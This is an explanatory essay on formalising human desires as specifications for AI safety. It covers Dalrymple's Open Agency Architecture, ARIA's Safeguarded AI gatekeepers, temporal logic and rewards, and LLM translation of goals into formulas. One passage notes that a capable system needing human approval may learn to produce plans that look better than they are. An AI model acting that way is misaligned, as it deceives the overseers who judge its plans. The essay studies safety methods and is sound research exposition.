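# Using language models to write human desires as formal specifications, and testing whether the specifications are enough

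## The proposal and the ideas it needs

AI safety researchers have proposed writing human desires as formal specifications to define what a powerful AI system may and may not do. A language model helps people express what they want in a language with exact meanings, so that a machine can check whether a given course of events complies. Other language models then look for a course of events that complies but still leaves people unhappy. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, proposed combining these steps in December 2022 as part of a much larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of that plan, with £59m.

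Suppose a parent wants a heating system to keep a baby's room warm at night. One language model turns the request into a rule that the temperature must stay between 18 and 21 degrees from seven in the evening until seven in the morning. A second model searches for a night that satisfies the rule but leaves the parent unhappy. It finds one where the room stays at 20 degrees but the fan is so loud that nobody sleeps. The parent adds a requirement about noise, and the second model searches again.

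Each requirement of this kind is a desideratum, one thing that people want to hold or never to happen, which they state separately so that someone can formalise and test it on its own. The rule about temperature has no exact meaning until somebody specifies what "the room" and "the temperature" refer to. This requires a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. It sets out the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, and how each action changes the state. For the baby's room, a state might consist of the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the heater's setting. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on) that is possible in the world model. A formal specification is a statement in the terms of the world model from which a machine can decide whether any given trajectory satisfies it.

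A specification can refer only to what the world model represents. If the model of the baby's room has no variable for sound, the parent cannot write the requirement about noise. The quiet night and the loud night are also the same trajectory in that model, so no search through it can find the difference.

### Three sets of trajectories

Three sets of trajectories let us say exactly what can go wrong. W contains the trajectories that people would accept, S contains those that their plain-language statement allows, and F contains those that the formal specification allows. If nothing has gone wrong, the three sets are equal.

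Suppose the first language model writes "at some minute" where the parent meant "at every minute", a difference of one symbol in most logics. F then contains a night on which the room reaches 20 degrees at eight o'clock and falls to 5 by midnight. The parent's words excluded that night, so the formula mistranslates them and F differs from S. The loud fan is a different kind of failure. The words "keep the room warm" allow it, so even a perfect translation would allow it. In this case the words misstate the parent's wish, and S differs from W.

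| Course of the night | Parent accepts it (W) | Words allow it (S) | "At every minute" allows it (F) | "At some minute" allows it (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees throughout, quiet | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 degrees throughout, loud fan | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 degrees at eight, 5 degrees by midnight | no | no | no | yes |
| 21.5 degrees for one minute, otherwise 20, quiet | yes | yes | no | yes |

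A formal specification is faithful if it allows exactly what the plain statement allows, F = S. It is sufficient if everything it allows is acceptable, F ⊆ W. An edge case is a trajectory in F but outside W, and red-teaming a specification means searching for edge cases. This differs from testing whether a system obeys the specification, because a system can obey it perfectly and still produce an unacceptable trajectory, as happened with the loud night.

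A faithful formula can be insufficient, because it leaves out whatever the words leave out. An unfaithful one can be sufficient if it errs on the strict side. In the last row of the table, "at every minute" forbids a harmless night because the formula replaces the vague word "warm" with an exact threshold of 21 degrees. Such strictness makes the system less useful but not less safe. However, a specification that forbids everything has an empty F, which lies inside any W, so it counts as sufficient even though no trajectory satisfies it. A claim of sufficiency therefore means little without some evidence that the system can reach a trajectory in F.

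You can't tell from an edge case alone whether the fault is in the person's words or in the formula. If the trajectory lies in S, the person has to add or change a desideratum, and if it lies outside S, only the formula needs correcting. The two kinds of fault are also checked differently. Back-translation turns a formula into plain language again so that people can compare it with what they asked for. It can check F against S because both exist as text. Nobody has written W down, so it can be checked only through people's reactions to particular cases, and people don't all react alike.

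Dalrymple asks for less than full sufficiency. A specification is sufficient for safety if everything it allows is safe, and the night with the loud fan is safe. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is his conjecture that people can find desiderata that are sufficient for safety.

### The elicitors and the plan around them

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, is the fullest early account of the plan. The plan uses language models called "elicitors" to work on desiderata. Some help people express their desires in the formal language of the world model. Others test whether the current list is enough by looking for extreme situations in which the desiderata hold but people are unhappy. Two of the sample desiderata are that the system should not raise anyone's probability of dying and should not physically hurt anyone. Most are prohibitions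 like these, because the purpose is to avoid catastrophe, not to capture everything people value. A few describe the system's task. The desiderata will often conflict, and the plan leaves the conflicts to a bargaining procedure among stakeholders.

The elicitors belong to the first of four stages. Language models close to human ability build the world model from existing science, and humans check it line by line. Where rival theories cannot be ranked by probability, the world model includes all of them so that later guarantees can cover the worst case. Meanwhile, the elicitors collect the desiderata. Each new concept in the world model may force people to revise desiderata they wrote earlier, so the plan includes a version-control system for preferences.

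In the second stage, a training process searches for a policy, a rule that uses the system's observations and actions so far to assign probabilities to its next action. Training takes place inside the world model, with reward based on the desiderata. Automated model checking then tries to prove that the policy satisfies all the desiderata with a probability inside a stated interval. In the third stage, people examine the policy with other safety techniques, such as trying to interpret its internal workings. In the fourth, they deploy it for a limited period, after which they can delete it and start over. The stated purpose is "building an AI system that helps us ethically end the acute risk period". The acute risk period is the years in which somebody might build an AI that nobody can control.

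The order of the stages makes edge cases more dangerous than they would be in an ordinary rulebook. Training rewards the policy only for satisfying the desiderata. If the easiest way to satisfy them depends on a part of F that nobody had thought about, a strong search will tend to find it. An optimiser may find such a case first, even if it is too odd to happen by accident.

Critics at the time mostly worried about parts of the plan other than the specification. Kolly and Segerie, in their explanation of the plan, objected to its cost and its many moving pieces, and one of them, looking back about two years later, complained most about the complete lack of prototypes. Dalrymple had estimated that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer commenting on the explanation found this very implausible, and also doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe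 in the way the plan requires. The reviewer's core disagreements concerned the world model, the proofs, and the politics of getting AI companies to accept the delay, but not the specification. Critics may have said little about the specification because it is the easier part, or because a plan that fails at the simulation would fail before a wrong specification could matter.

### Why a proof needs a specification

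Dalrymple's argument for proof begins with the weakness of testing. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, considers two common practices. Evaluators put a finite set of questions to an AI model and estimate how often the answers are unsafe, and skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. If either group finds a problem, there is one. If they find none, they have learned little about the inputs they did not try. What he would like is a guarantee of the following form, where I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions for the environment in which the system will run:

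for every C in I, the probability that the trajectory starting from C is unsafe is at most p.

A proof can establish a statement about infinitely many conditions, which no finite number of tests can do. But the statement to be proved here contains the word "unsafe", so somebody must first specify which trajectories are unsafe. In most cases that means specifying events in the world. A specification that mentions only a system's inputs and outputs can express a few useful properties, such as that small disturbances of the input do not change the answer, but as Dalrymple points out, it cannot express any physical kind of safety. For that, a specification needs to refer to a world model.

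His example limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to one in ten thousand. (The picture with three sets is therefore a simplification. In an uncertain world, a controller can produce many possible trajectories, and the proof bounds the probability of the bad ones.) A machine can check the arithmetic and the comparison with doing nothing, but not whether the definition of "harmed" is complete. If the definition covers broken bones and omits hearing loss, the proof still holds, and a controller proven to meet the specification may deafen people.

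*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how the company's language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The properties are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and in a modelled processor and operating system. A library that always exited normally but gave wrong answers would pass, unless an assertion in its own code checked the answers.

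Programmers call this kind of fault a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines it as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If F is the set of runs that end without a crash and W is the set of runs that do what the users wanted, a run with a logic bug that doesn't cause a crash is in F but not in W. Such runs are edge cases in the sense defined above, and they occur even though intent is far clearer in software than in most human affairs.

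Dalrymple turns to proof because red-teaming an AI model gives so little assurance about what the testers did not try. Proof moves the uncertainty from the model's behaviour to the specification, which the elicitors then red-team, because nobody can prove that F lies inside W while W exists only in people's reactions. Red-teaming a specification has the same limits that he describes for red-teaming a model. The change may still be worthwhile, because a specification is shorter than a neural network, people can read it, and it doesn't change while they examine it.

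### From the plan to a funded programme

In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, published a roadmap for a small version of the architecture that institutions could use for ordinary decisions such as dividing a public budget. They proposed eliciting preferences by asking participants which features of a decision they cared about, suggesting a measure for each, and letting people adjust the weights while watching how the options changed rank. For fairness they suggested the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. The roadmap's list of necessary steps covers the options, their consequences, people's preferences and the final choice. It includes the first half of the elicitors' job but not the second, which is to look for outcomes that the measures miss. For example, a budget that gives everybody equally little would score perfectly on the Gini coefficient.

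Both halves returned when Dalrymple became a programme director at ARIA and published his thesis in early 2024. The central idea was now a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and make sure that system stayed within agreed specifications. Dalrymple divided the work into scaffolding (languages, software and interfaces), machine learning, and applications. The interface work was to cover "eliciting formal explainable goals from stakeholders", red-teaming, and writing new safety specifications when the old ones fell short. He also hoped that if scientists around the world came to agree that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years, and could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way, countries and companies would have a reason to cooperate on that path and stop racing.

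In its February 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA (2025) offered £14.2m for three to six teams to build the software backend and the interfaces. Its examples of interface work included eliciting safety specifications from diverse stakeholders, updating them in response to counterexamples, and reviewing sample trajectories, either as a quick check or for fuller red-teaming. ARIA also planned to grant £18m to a single organisation for the machine-learning agenda.

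ARIA never awarded that grant. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to produce would soon arrive without it, and that the agency would probably have chosen no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop, and they then cancelled it. ARIA next dropped a planned second phase on cyber-physical systems (power grids, supply chains and other places where software acts on physical processes) and turned to cybersecurity, according to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. One of them gives an idea of what elicitation involves without elicitors. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, a team from the start-up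 HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

Dalrymple has since moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from before its launch, succeeded him as director. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, puts the £18m into tooling and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The aim is now to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. (The labels moved as well, which can confuse anyone reading the documents side by side: "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2024 and means applications now.)

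The new thesis keeps the work on specifications, and Ammann gives it a stronger justification than the first thesis did. As AI systems take over the search for proofs and small trusted programs check the results, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and these are what humans most need to understand. The new thesis gives separate names to the two halves of the elicitors' job. "Elicitation" means helping stakeholders to articulate and reflect on their goals and requirements, including when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several parties. "Auditing" means letting people build justified confidence in specifications and assumptions "by surfacing edge cases, counterexamples, hidden assumptions". This is wider than the 2022 job because it covers the world model's assumptions as well as the list of desiderata. Ammann presents both as capabilities that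 the programme would like to see developed, which is evidence of what the funders think is missing but doesn't show that any method works.

Work on who gets a say in the specifications also continues, partly because of an earlier change to the 2024 thesis. The first version placed this work in the machine-learning area, but Dalrymple moved it to the scaffolding in a revised version, so the later cancellation did not affect it. ARIA's *Funded projects* also still lists a project on the theory of specification languages as active.

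The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its applications are now in areas where intent is easiest to state. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall. Specifying what a firewall should block is far easier than specifying what would leave a population unhappy, so we would learn a good deal about proofs from a successful demonstration, but less about specifying desires. The current funding does include a version of the method's second half, testing whether specifications are enough. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites "Blue Teams" to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs of their key properties under clearly stated assumptions, while a central red-teaming partner attacks each verified system. If the proof checker is sound, an attack that succeeds must have exploited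 something the specification left out or something the model of the environment got wrong.

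## What a desire looks like in a formal language, and why not leave it in plain words

Dalrymple uses hearing to illustrate how a simple rule can protect something complicated. As Kolly and Segerie report the example, you can be confident that your hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. The rule ignores how good the music is, and it forbids many loud concerts that people enjoy and that would do them little harm. But it is already close to a formula, so it is a convenient example for comparing the formal languages engineers use.

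### Always, never and until

Temporal logic is a family of languages for stating what has to hold over time. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) uses traffic lights to explain one of them, TLA+, which describes the design of software. TLA+ represents a system as a set of behaviours, each a sequence of states such as green, yellow, red. A plain statement like "light four is green" is true or false in a single state. Temporal operators extend such statements to later states. "Always P", or □P, is true if P holds now and in every later state. "Eventually P", or ◇P, is true if P holds now or in at least one later state. In the baby's room, the slip from "every minute" to "some minute" replaced □ with ◇.

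In this notation, Dalrymple's rule becomes

∀i □(Lᵢ < 80)

Here ∀i means "for every person i", and Lᵢ is the sound level in decibels at that person's ears. The formula means that the sound at anyone's ears never reaches 80 decibels.

"Never P" is written □¬P, where ¬ means "not". "Until" needs its own symbol, U. The formula P U Q is true if Q holds at some point and P holds in every state before that. An engineer could write "off U protected" to require that the amplifiers stay off until everyone near the stage is wearing ear protection. The formula also requires that everyone puts on ear protection at some point, which the engineer may not have meant. Logicians have a second, weaker "until" without that requirement. English uses the same word for both, so whoever translates the sentence has to find out which one the speaker meant.

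The formula for hearing means nothing until a world model gives a value to Lᵢ. The model has to contain people, the positions of their ears, and the sound pressure at those positions. It also has to describe how the system's actions change that pressure, which for a concert hall involves loudspeakers, walls and distances. The decibel itself has a definition:

L = 20 log₁₀(p / p₀)

where p is the sound pressure and p₀ is 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest sound that a healthy young person can hear. A level of 80 decibels corresponds to 0.2 pascals.

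The pressure in a sound wave swings above and below its resting value many times a second, so p has to be an average over some period, and Dalrymple's short version of the rule leaves out its length. That length can determine whether a day's noise breaks the rule. British law on noise at work also has a threshold of 80 decibels, but it averages exposure over a working day or week. Over an eight-hour day, one hour at 89 decibels followed by seven hours of silence averages just below 80. With a one-second average, the same day breaks the rule for an hour. The symbol □ covers only the states in the model. If the model moves forward one minute at a time, a bang between two steps doesn't appear in any state, so the formula can't rule it out.

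To protect hearing, the formula relies on the scientific claim that sound below 80 decibels doesn't damage people's ears. The formula therefore contains no term for hearing, and the model needs no theory of the inner ear. Audiologists have to confirm the claim, because a proof checker can't.

Temporal logic is good at expressing order and permanence. In its standard form, it gives only a yes or a no, so a second at 81 decibels and an hour at 130 count as the same violation of a noise limit. It also evaluates one trajectory at a time, so it can't express how likely something is or compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

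### Goals, rewards and features

Planning software usually works with a simpler kind of specification. A planner is a program that receives a starting state, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal condition. It then searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the condition is true. For a concert, the condition might be

played ∧ ∀i normal(i)

where ∧ means "and", "played" is true once the band has finished its set, and normal(i) is true if person i has normal hearing. A goal condition of this kind lets people name the thing they care about, normal hearing, and not a stand-in like decibels. In return, the world model has to predict what noise does to ears. The planner checks the condition only in the last state, so a plan that causes pain at ten o'clock and leaves everyone's hearing normal at midnight succeeds. Some later planning languages allow constraints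 on the route as well, and these constraints are in effect small temporal formulas.

A reward function gives a number to each step, and the system tries to make the total as large as possible. A reward for each minute of music could be

R = 1 − 0.1 × max(0, L − 80)

where L is now the level at the loudest seat. The term max(0, L − 80) is the number of decibels above 80, or zero if the level is lower. A minute of music earns one point, every excess decibel costs a tenth of a point, and a minute without music earns nothing. Unlike a temporal formula, a reward can express degrees and trade-offs. Its weakness is that it can't forbid anything outright. As long as the penalty is finite, enough extra music will make up for it. A reward also doesn't define the set F of allowed trajectories until somebody decides how large the total has to be.

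The Open Agency Architecture uses rewards that depend on time. Kolly and Segerie describe rewards that turn negative after a time limit unless the system has stopped and moved smoothly into a shutdown state. This gives people a shutdown timer, but not a way to shut the system down whenever they choose.

When Dalrymple published the architecture, he put the desiderata in a form that lies between a temporal formula and a reward. Each one is a feature, a function that takes a finite trajectory and returns a number no greater than 0. In these terms, his deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can find understandable features with two properties. If all of them are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that humanity survives, and keeping them at 0 is feasible with technology that science can reach. For hearing, a feature could be

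f(τ) = min(0, 80 − M(τ))

where τ is a trajectory and M(τ) is the highest level that reaches anyone's ears during it. If the level never goes above 80, f is 0. If it peaks at 95, f is −15.

Because no feature can be above 0, a good score on one desideratum can't make up for a bad score on another, which is the trade-off that makes rewards risky. If the features of a trajectory add up to at least −ε, for some small number ε, then each feature must also be at least −ε. But what counts as "near 0" depends on the units. One excess decibel and one death could both count as −1, so somebody has to choose the scales, and that choice is a value judgement even though it looks like a technical detail.

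The forms disagree even about simple evenings:

| Evening | ∀i □(Lᵢ < 80) | Goal condition | Total reward | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes of music at 78 decibels | satisfied | satisfied | 120 | 0 |
| 119 minutes at 78 decibels, one at 95 | violated | satisfied | 118.5 | −15 |
| 120 minutes at 95 decibels | violated | depends on the model of the ear | −60 | −15 |
| no music | satisfied | violated | 0 | 0 |

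The reward scores the evening with one loud minute almost as high as the best evening and far above a silent one, whereas the temporal formula rejects the evening with the loud minute and accepts the silent one. The loudness feature records only the peak, so it has the same value for one loud minute as for two loud hours. An engineer could fix this by adding up the excess loudness over time, but would then have to decide how many minutes at 85 decibels are as bad as one minute at 95.

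Most of the desiderata Dalrymple had in mind were more abstract than a limit on noise. Kolly and Segerie explain that he proposed to represent them as violations of Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is the set of variables through which the inside of something, such as a person's body, interacts with the outside world. These features would cover violence and pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but probably not cancer, which develops inside it.

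### A bound on harm compared with doing nothing

None of these formulas mentions chance, and none of them separates the harm that a system causes from harm that would have happened anyway. Dalrymple's limit of one in ten thousand does both. We can write it as

P(∃i: Hᵢ(π) ∧ ¬Hᵢ(0)) ≤ 10⁻⁴

P stands for probability, ∃i for "there is at least one person i", and π for the controller. Hᵢ(π) means person i is harmed when the controller runs, and Hᵢ(0) means the same person is harmed when the controller does nothing. To evaluate the formula, the world model has to simulate the same day twice, once with the controller running and once with it doing nothing, keeping the weather, faults and other chance events the same.

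A simpler formula would require only that the controller not raise the probability of harm by more than one in ten thousand. It doesn't need the matched pair of days, but it lets the controller harm some people if it spares as many others. Suppose five people in a town would go deaf next year without the controller. With it, those five keep their hearing and five others go deaf. The simpler formula permits this because the chance that a randomly chosen resident goes deaf is the same as before. Dalrymple's version forbids it because it counts the five people who would otherwise have been unharmed.

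The comparison requires a clear definition of "doing nothing". If the controller runs a power grid, doing nothing may mean a blackout, and then almost anything the controller does looks harmless by comparison. A system can also satisfy the bound without helping anyone.

"Harm" is the hardest term to define. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of requiring that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They point out that this requirement becomes a formal specification only when both harm and causation have formal definitions. Neither is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They add that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular context. The 80-decibel rule does this by replacing "harm to hearing" with a quantity that a microphone can measure, in the one setting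 where that replacement is reasonable.

### From no specification to a formal one

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification. The paper ranks ways of specifying safety, from no specification at the bottom to a fully formal one at the top. One of the levels in between is a plain-language text read and applied by a black-box model, so nobody can follow how the model reaches its verdicts.

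For the concert hall, the bottom rung of the ladder is training a system and watching what it does. The middle rung is writing "don't play anything loud enough to damage people's hearing" and letting a language model judge each evening against that rule. The top rung is writing the formula with □.

Because adequate specifications are hard to write, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers may want to use several at once, or a probability distribution over many. Where nobody can define the bad behaviour formally, they accept an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm as a weaker kind of guarantee. Some specifications mix formal logic with a learned model and are easy to mistake for fully formal ones. For example, an engineer could write □ok(s), where ok(s) is a neural network's classification of the state s. This is a correct temporal formula, and a machine could in principle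 prove that a controller satisfies it. But the proof would guarantee only that the network classifies every state the controller reaches as ok, and the network may be wrong.

AI companies currently use plain language to specify most of what they want from their models. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long text that mostly explains reasons and relies on the model's judgement, with a short list of things Claude must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times during 2025, ranks instructions by who gave them and illustrates many of its rules with examples of good and bad answers. Neither company had to build a world model first, because a language model trained on human writing already has some grasp of what "hurt" means and can apply the word to situations for which nobody defined a variable. A language model told to "let the baby sleep" might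 well reject the loud fan, which the rule about temperature cannot exclude.

However, a plain-language text doesn't determine F on its own. The trajectories it allows depend on the model that reads it, so they can change when the company trains a new model, even if nobody edits the text.

Lawyers call this trade-off the choice between rules and standards, and laws often combine the two. British law on noise gives employers definite duties at 80 decibels, and also tells them to reduce the risk from noise as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer can check the threshold in advance with a meter. The vaguer duty covers cases that the threshold misses, but employers may not learn exactly what it requires until an inspector or a court has to apply it. That works for noise at work because society can survive a wrong decision and correct it afterwards, but Dalrymple's plan is about harms that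 would leave nobody to correct the decision.

### What formality offers

A formula's first advantage is that its meaning stays the same. A powerful system that has to satisfy a plain-language text benefits from any lenient reading of it. If a black-box model does the reading, the system may also find situations that the model misjudges. A formula doesn't have these weaknesses, although its definitions may still have gaps. The second advantage is that people can see exactly what a formal claim covers. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions and a match between the formal description and the deployed system. The paper treats these limits as the conditions that make formal evidence meaningful, because other people can inspect them.

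Numbers also let society set a standard. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. If developers had to provide quantitative assessments, a government could require, for example, that accidents of a given size happen fewer than a certain number of times a year. The bridge comparison illustrates the value of theory well, but it is weaker for specifications because everybody agrees on what counts as a collapsed bridge.

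The third advantage is that machines can check proofs, which has become much more valuable now that proofs are easy to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model makes up a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He expected the hard part to become defining the specification correctly.

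Ten months later, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, produced the proofs about the 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. No person will ever read proofs that long, and nobody needs to, because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, checked them.

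*Pre-QED* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem built formal specifications from existing fuzz tests of software libraries. In a fuzz test, a small program called a harness feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. The libraries and their harnesses came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests. Anthropic and Theorem's pipeline compiles each library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It then combines the program with Theorem's formal description of how RISC-V and Linux processes behave, and with the property that the program never crashes. The resulting specification is, in essence, that the fuzz test always passes. A Claude agent then looks for a proof. If it finds a real bug, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new specification for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

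No person wrote any part of these specifications by hand. With the limit on input size, their content comes to roughly this:

∀x (size(x) < 64 MB → exits(x))

Here ∀x means "for every input x", exits(x) means that the program exits normally on that input, and → means "if … then". The original fuzz tests covered only the inputs that somebody had tried. The pipeline found hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing would be unlikely to reach because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. But nobody had to find out what users of the 123 libraries wanted, because almost everyone wants programs not to crash, and the people who wrote the harnesses had already decided which functions to test and which checks to include.

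The study is therefore strong evidence that proving has become easy, but it doesn't settle whether writing specifications has. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a less automatic case. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the code of a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they don't think such a run can show whether the code is correct, since "a checked proof only verifies its own model and spec". They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they benefit if writing specifications remains a job for experts. Still, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gives their argument some support. It audited a benchmark and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong,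 although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one.

### Who can read the formula

The main objection to formality is that people are bad at checking formal texts. Dalrymple raised it himself in the Q&A he posted under his plan in 2022. Nobody has a formal specification of their wishes in their head, so people can come to trust one only through some informal process. Specifications of what people want also tend to be long, and people judge formal statements poorly even at a few hundred lines. Since informal judgement is needed anyway, the objection goes, we could drop the specification and ask people directly whether a plan will lead to good outcomes.

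Keles makes a related argument about software. A failed test produces a bug report, which a person can read and confirm. A finished verification produces a proof that nobody needs to review, but somebody does need to review the definitions, models and proof checker behind it, and these are hard to check. A single mistake in a definition can ruin a proof, because a proof has to rule out every bad case, while a bug report only has to show one. He thinks people should state which properties they verified instead of calling software "formally verified". He mentions two famous verified systems, the compiler CompCert and the operating system core seL4, which went through extensive peer review and still had bugs. He estimates that AI has multiplied the amount of such software by perhaps a thousand, and reviewers can't keep up.

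Anthropic and Theorem's approach reduces how much people have to trust. Because they proved facts about the compiled program, they didn't have to trust the compiler or model each programming language. Keles welcomes this but considers it a small part of the problem, since people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux. He also thinks correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users. A database has a fairly clear notion of correct behaviour, while a user interface has guidelines, requests and matters of taste, and he calls trying to verify such things as a whole hopeless. Correctness is surely hardest to define for human desires in general, which is a reason not to expect the success with crashes to carry over to them.

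In his 2022 reply, Dalrymple argued that people's informal judgements of outcomes, the alternative to a formal specification, are faulty and inconsistent. They differ between people, within one person, and between situations that ought to count as the same, and people are even worse at judging plans than outcomes. He added that the formal property only has to guarantee conservatively that some of the worst things stay limited and that everyone keeps a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for their previous standard of living. He also pointed out that societies have used laws to draw increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad, and he believes this has done a lot to reduce bad things overall.

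The first part of the reply is true, but it is also a problem for his own method. If people's reactions to outcomes are unreliable, so are their reactions to the edge cases that the elicitors find, and nobody has another way of comparing F with W. Formality changes when people make these judgements and how many they have to make. They can judge a fixed text before anything happens, take their time, and notice where they disagree. If a system instead consults them about each plan, they have to judge a stream of proposals, and a capable system that needs their approval may learn to produce plans that look better than they are.

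Dalrymple's argument from law is a reason to write prohibitions down and make them precise, but it is little evidence on whether they should be formal enough for a machine to check. Laws are in plain language, and people have always interpreted them. The noise regulations still contain the word "reasonably". A smaller problem is that he gave no data, and it would be hard to separate the effect of written laws from that of courts, police and growing wealth.

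Lowering the target is the strongest part of the reply because it shortens the text that people have to check. They can read thirty limits like the one on noise, but they can't audit a complete formal account of human values. The short formulas still depend on a long world model. A reader can quickly check the threshold in ∀i □(Lᵢ < 80), but to know what Lᵢ stands for, somebody has to check the acoustics, the averaging period and the definition of a person. The plan gives this work to the humans who review the world model line by line, so most of the auditing problem moves to that review.

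Dalrymple didn't think formal specifications were ideal either. When a commenter asked whether people should find ways to trust AI systems without vetting every change to a world model, he agreed, and wrote that he would prefer to trust them more as virtuous moral agents than as safety-critical machinery. But he feared that such plans would not succeed before somebody built artificial general intelligence. Anthropic is betting on the approach he preferred with its 2026 constitution, which emphasises judgement.

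## Translating plain words into formulas

People can seldom write what they want as a formula, so the method uses a language model to translate for them. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives an example in which someone wants a projector's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, and a language model has to express this in signal temporal logic. This logic adds measured quantities and time intervals to the operators □ and ◇. The formula □[0,300] P means that P holds at every moment of the next 300 seconds, and ◇[0,300] P means that it holds at at least one of those moments.

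### From a sentence to a formula

The model first has to find the terms of the request: the blind, the state of being closed, and the period of five minutes. It then ties these terms to the world model. "Closed" becomes a variable that is true or false at each moment, and five minutes become 300 because the world model counts in seconds. Then it drafts a formula. In Ye and Yin's example, the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote

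◇[0,300] closed

A syntax check doesn't catch this mistake, because the formula is well formed, but a test on an example would. A trajectory in which the blind closes for one second and then stays open satisfies the formula, although the user's words rule it out. The model only has to replace ◇ with □ to fix the formula.

Tying the terms to the world model fails if the world model has no variable for what the person means. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested how well six models from 2025 translated 90 goals for video-game tests into PDDL, the standard language for planning software. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the goals in ordinary English, and most of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the world models. Half of the goals had no correct translation, for example because the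 world model lacked the necessary terms, and the models should have refused these. The models were right on 92% to 96% of all the goals, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 goals it should have refused. This happened more often with an earlier prompt that lacked examples of reasons to refuse. Such a formula is worse than a refusal, because the user receives something that looks like an answer.

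Revising a translation helps only if something reveals the mistake. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, had four models translate logic problems, scheduling and optimisation problems, and planning tasks. In logic and planning, nearly all the wrong translations ran without an error message, so repairing only those that crashed improved nothing. Asking each model to review its own translations broke 1,006 of the 8,559 that had been correct (11.8%), more than it repaired. Generating several drafts and choosing among them helped little, because a model tends to repeat the same mistakes across drafts. On one set of 500 logic problems, three drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different answers on only seven.

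Fixed checks did better. Vaccarino and colleagues' program, for example, compares the number of objects in the text with the number in the formal file, or tests whether any sequence of actions could reach the goal. It reports the specific problems it finds to the model, and keeps the model's new version only if fewer problems remain. With these checks, revision ruined 1.3% of the correct translations, and average accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points over the first drafts. The main weakness is that the program can miss omissions, because a translation that leaves out a condition can still run without errors. Leaving out a condition also makes F larger, which is the dangerous direction.

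### Learning from reversed pairs

To train a translator, developers need pairs of plain sentences and correct formulas, but few such pairs exist. Formal texts without a plain version are easier to find. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 Wu and colleagues noticed that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than the reverse. They proposed translating formal texts into English to produce training data for the harder direction, and Jiang and colleagues did so on a large scale two years later.

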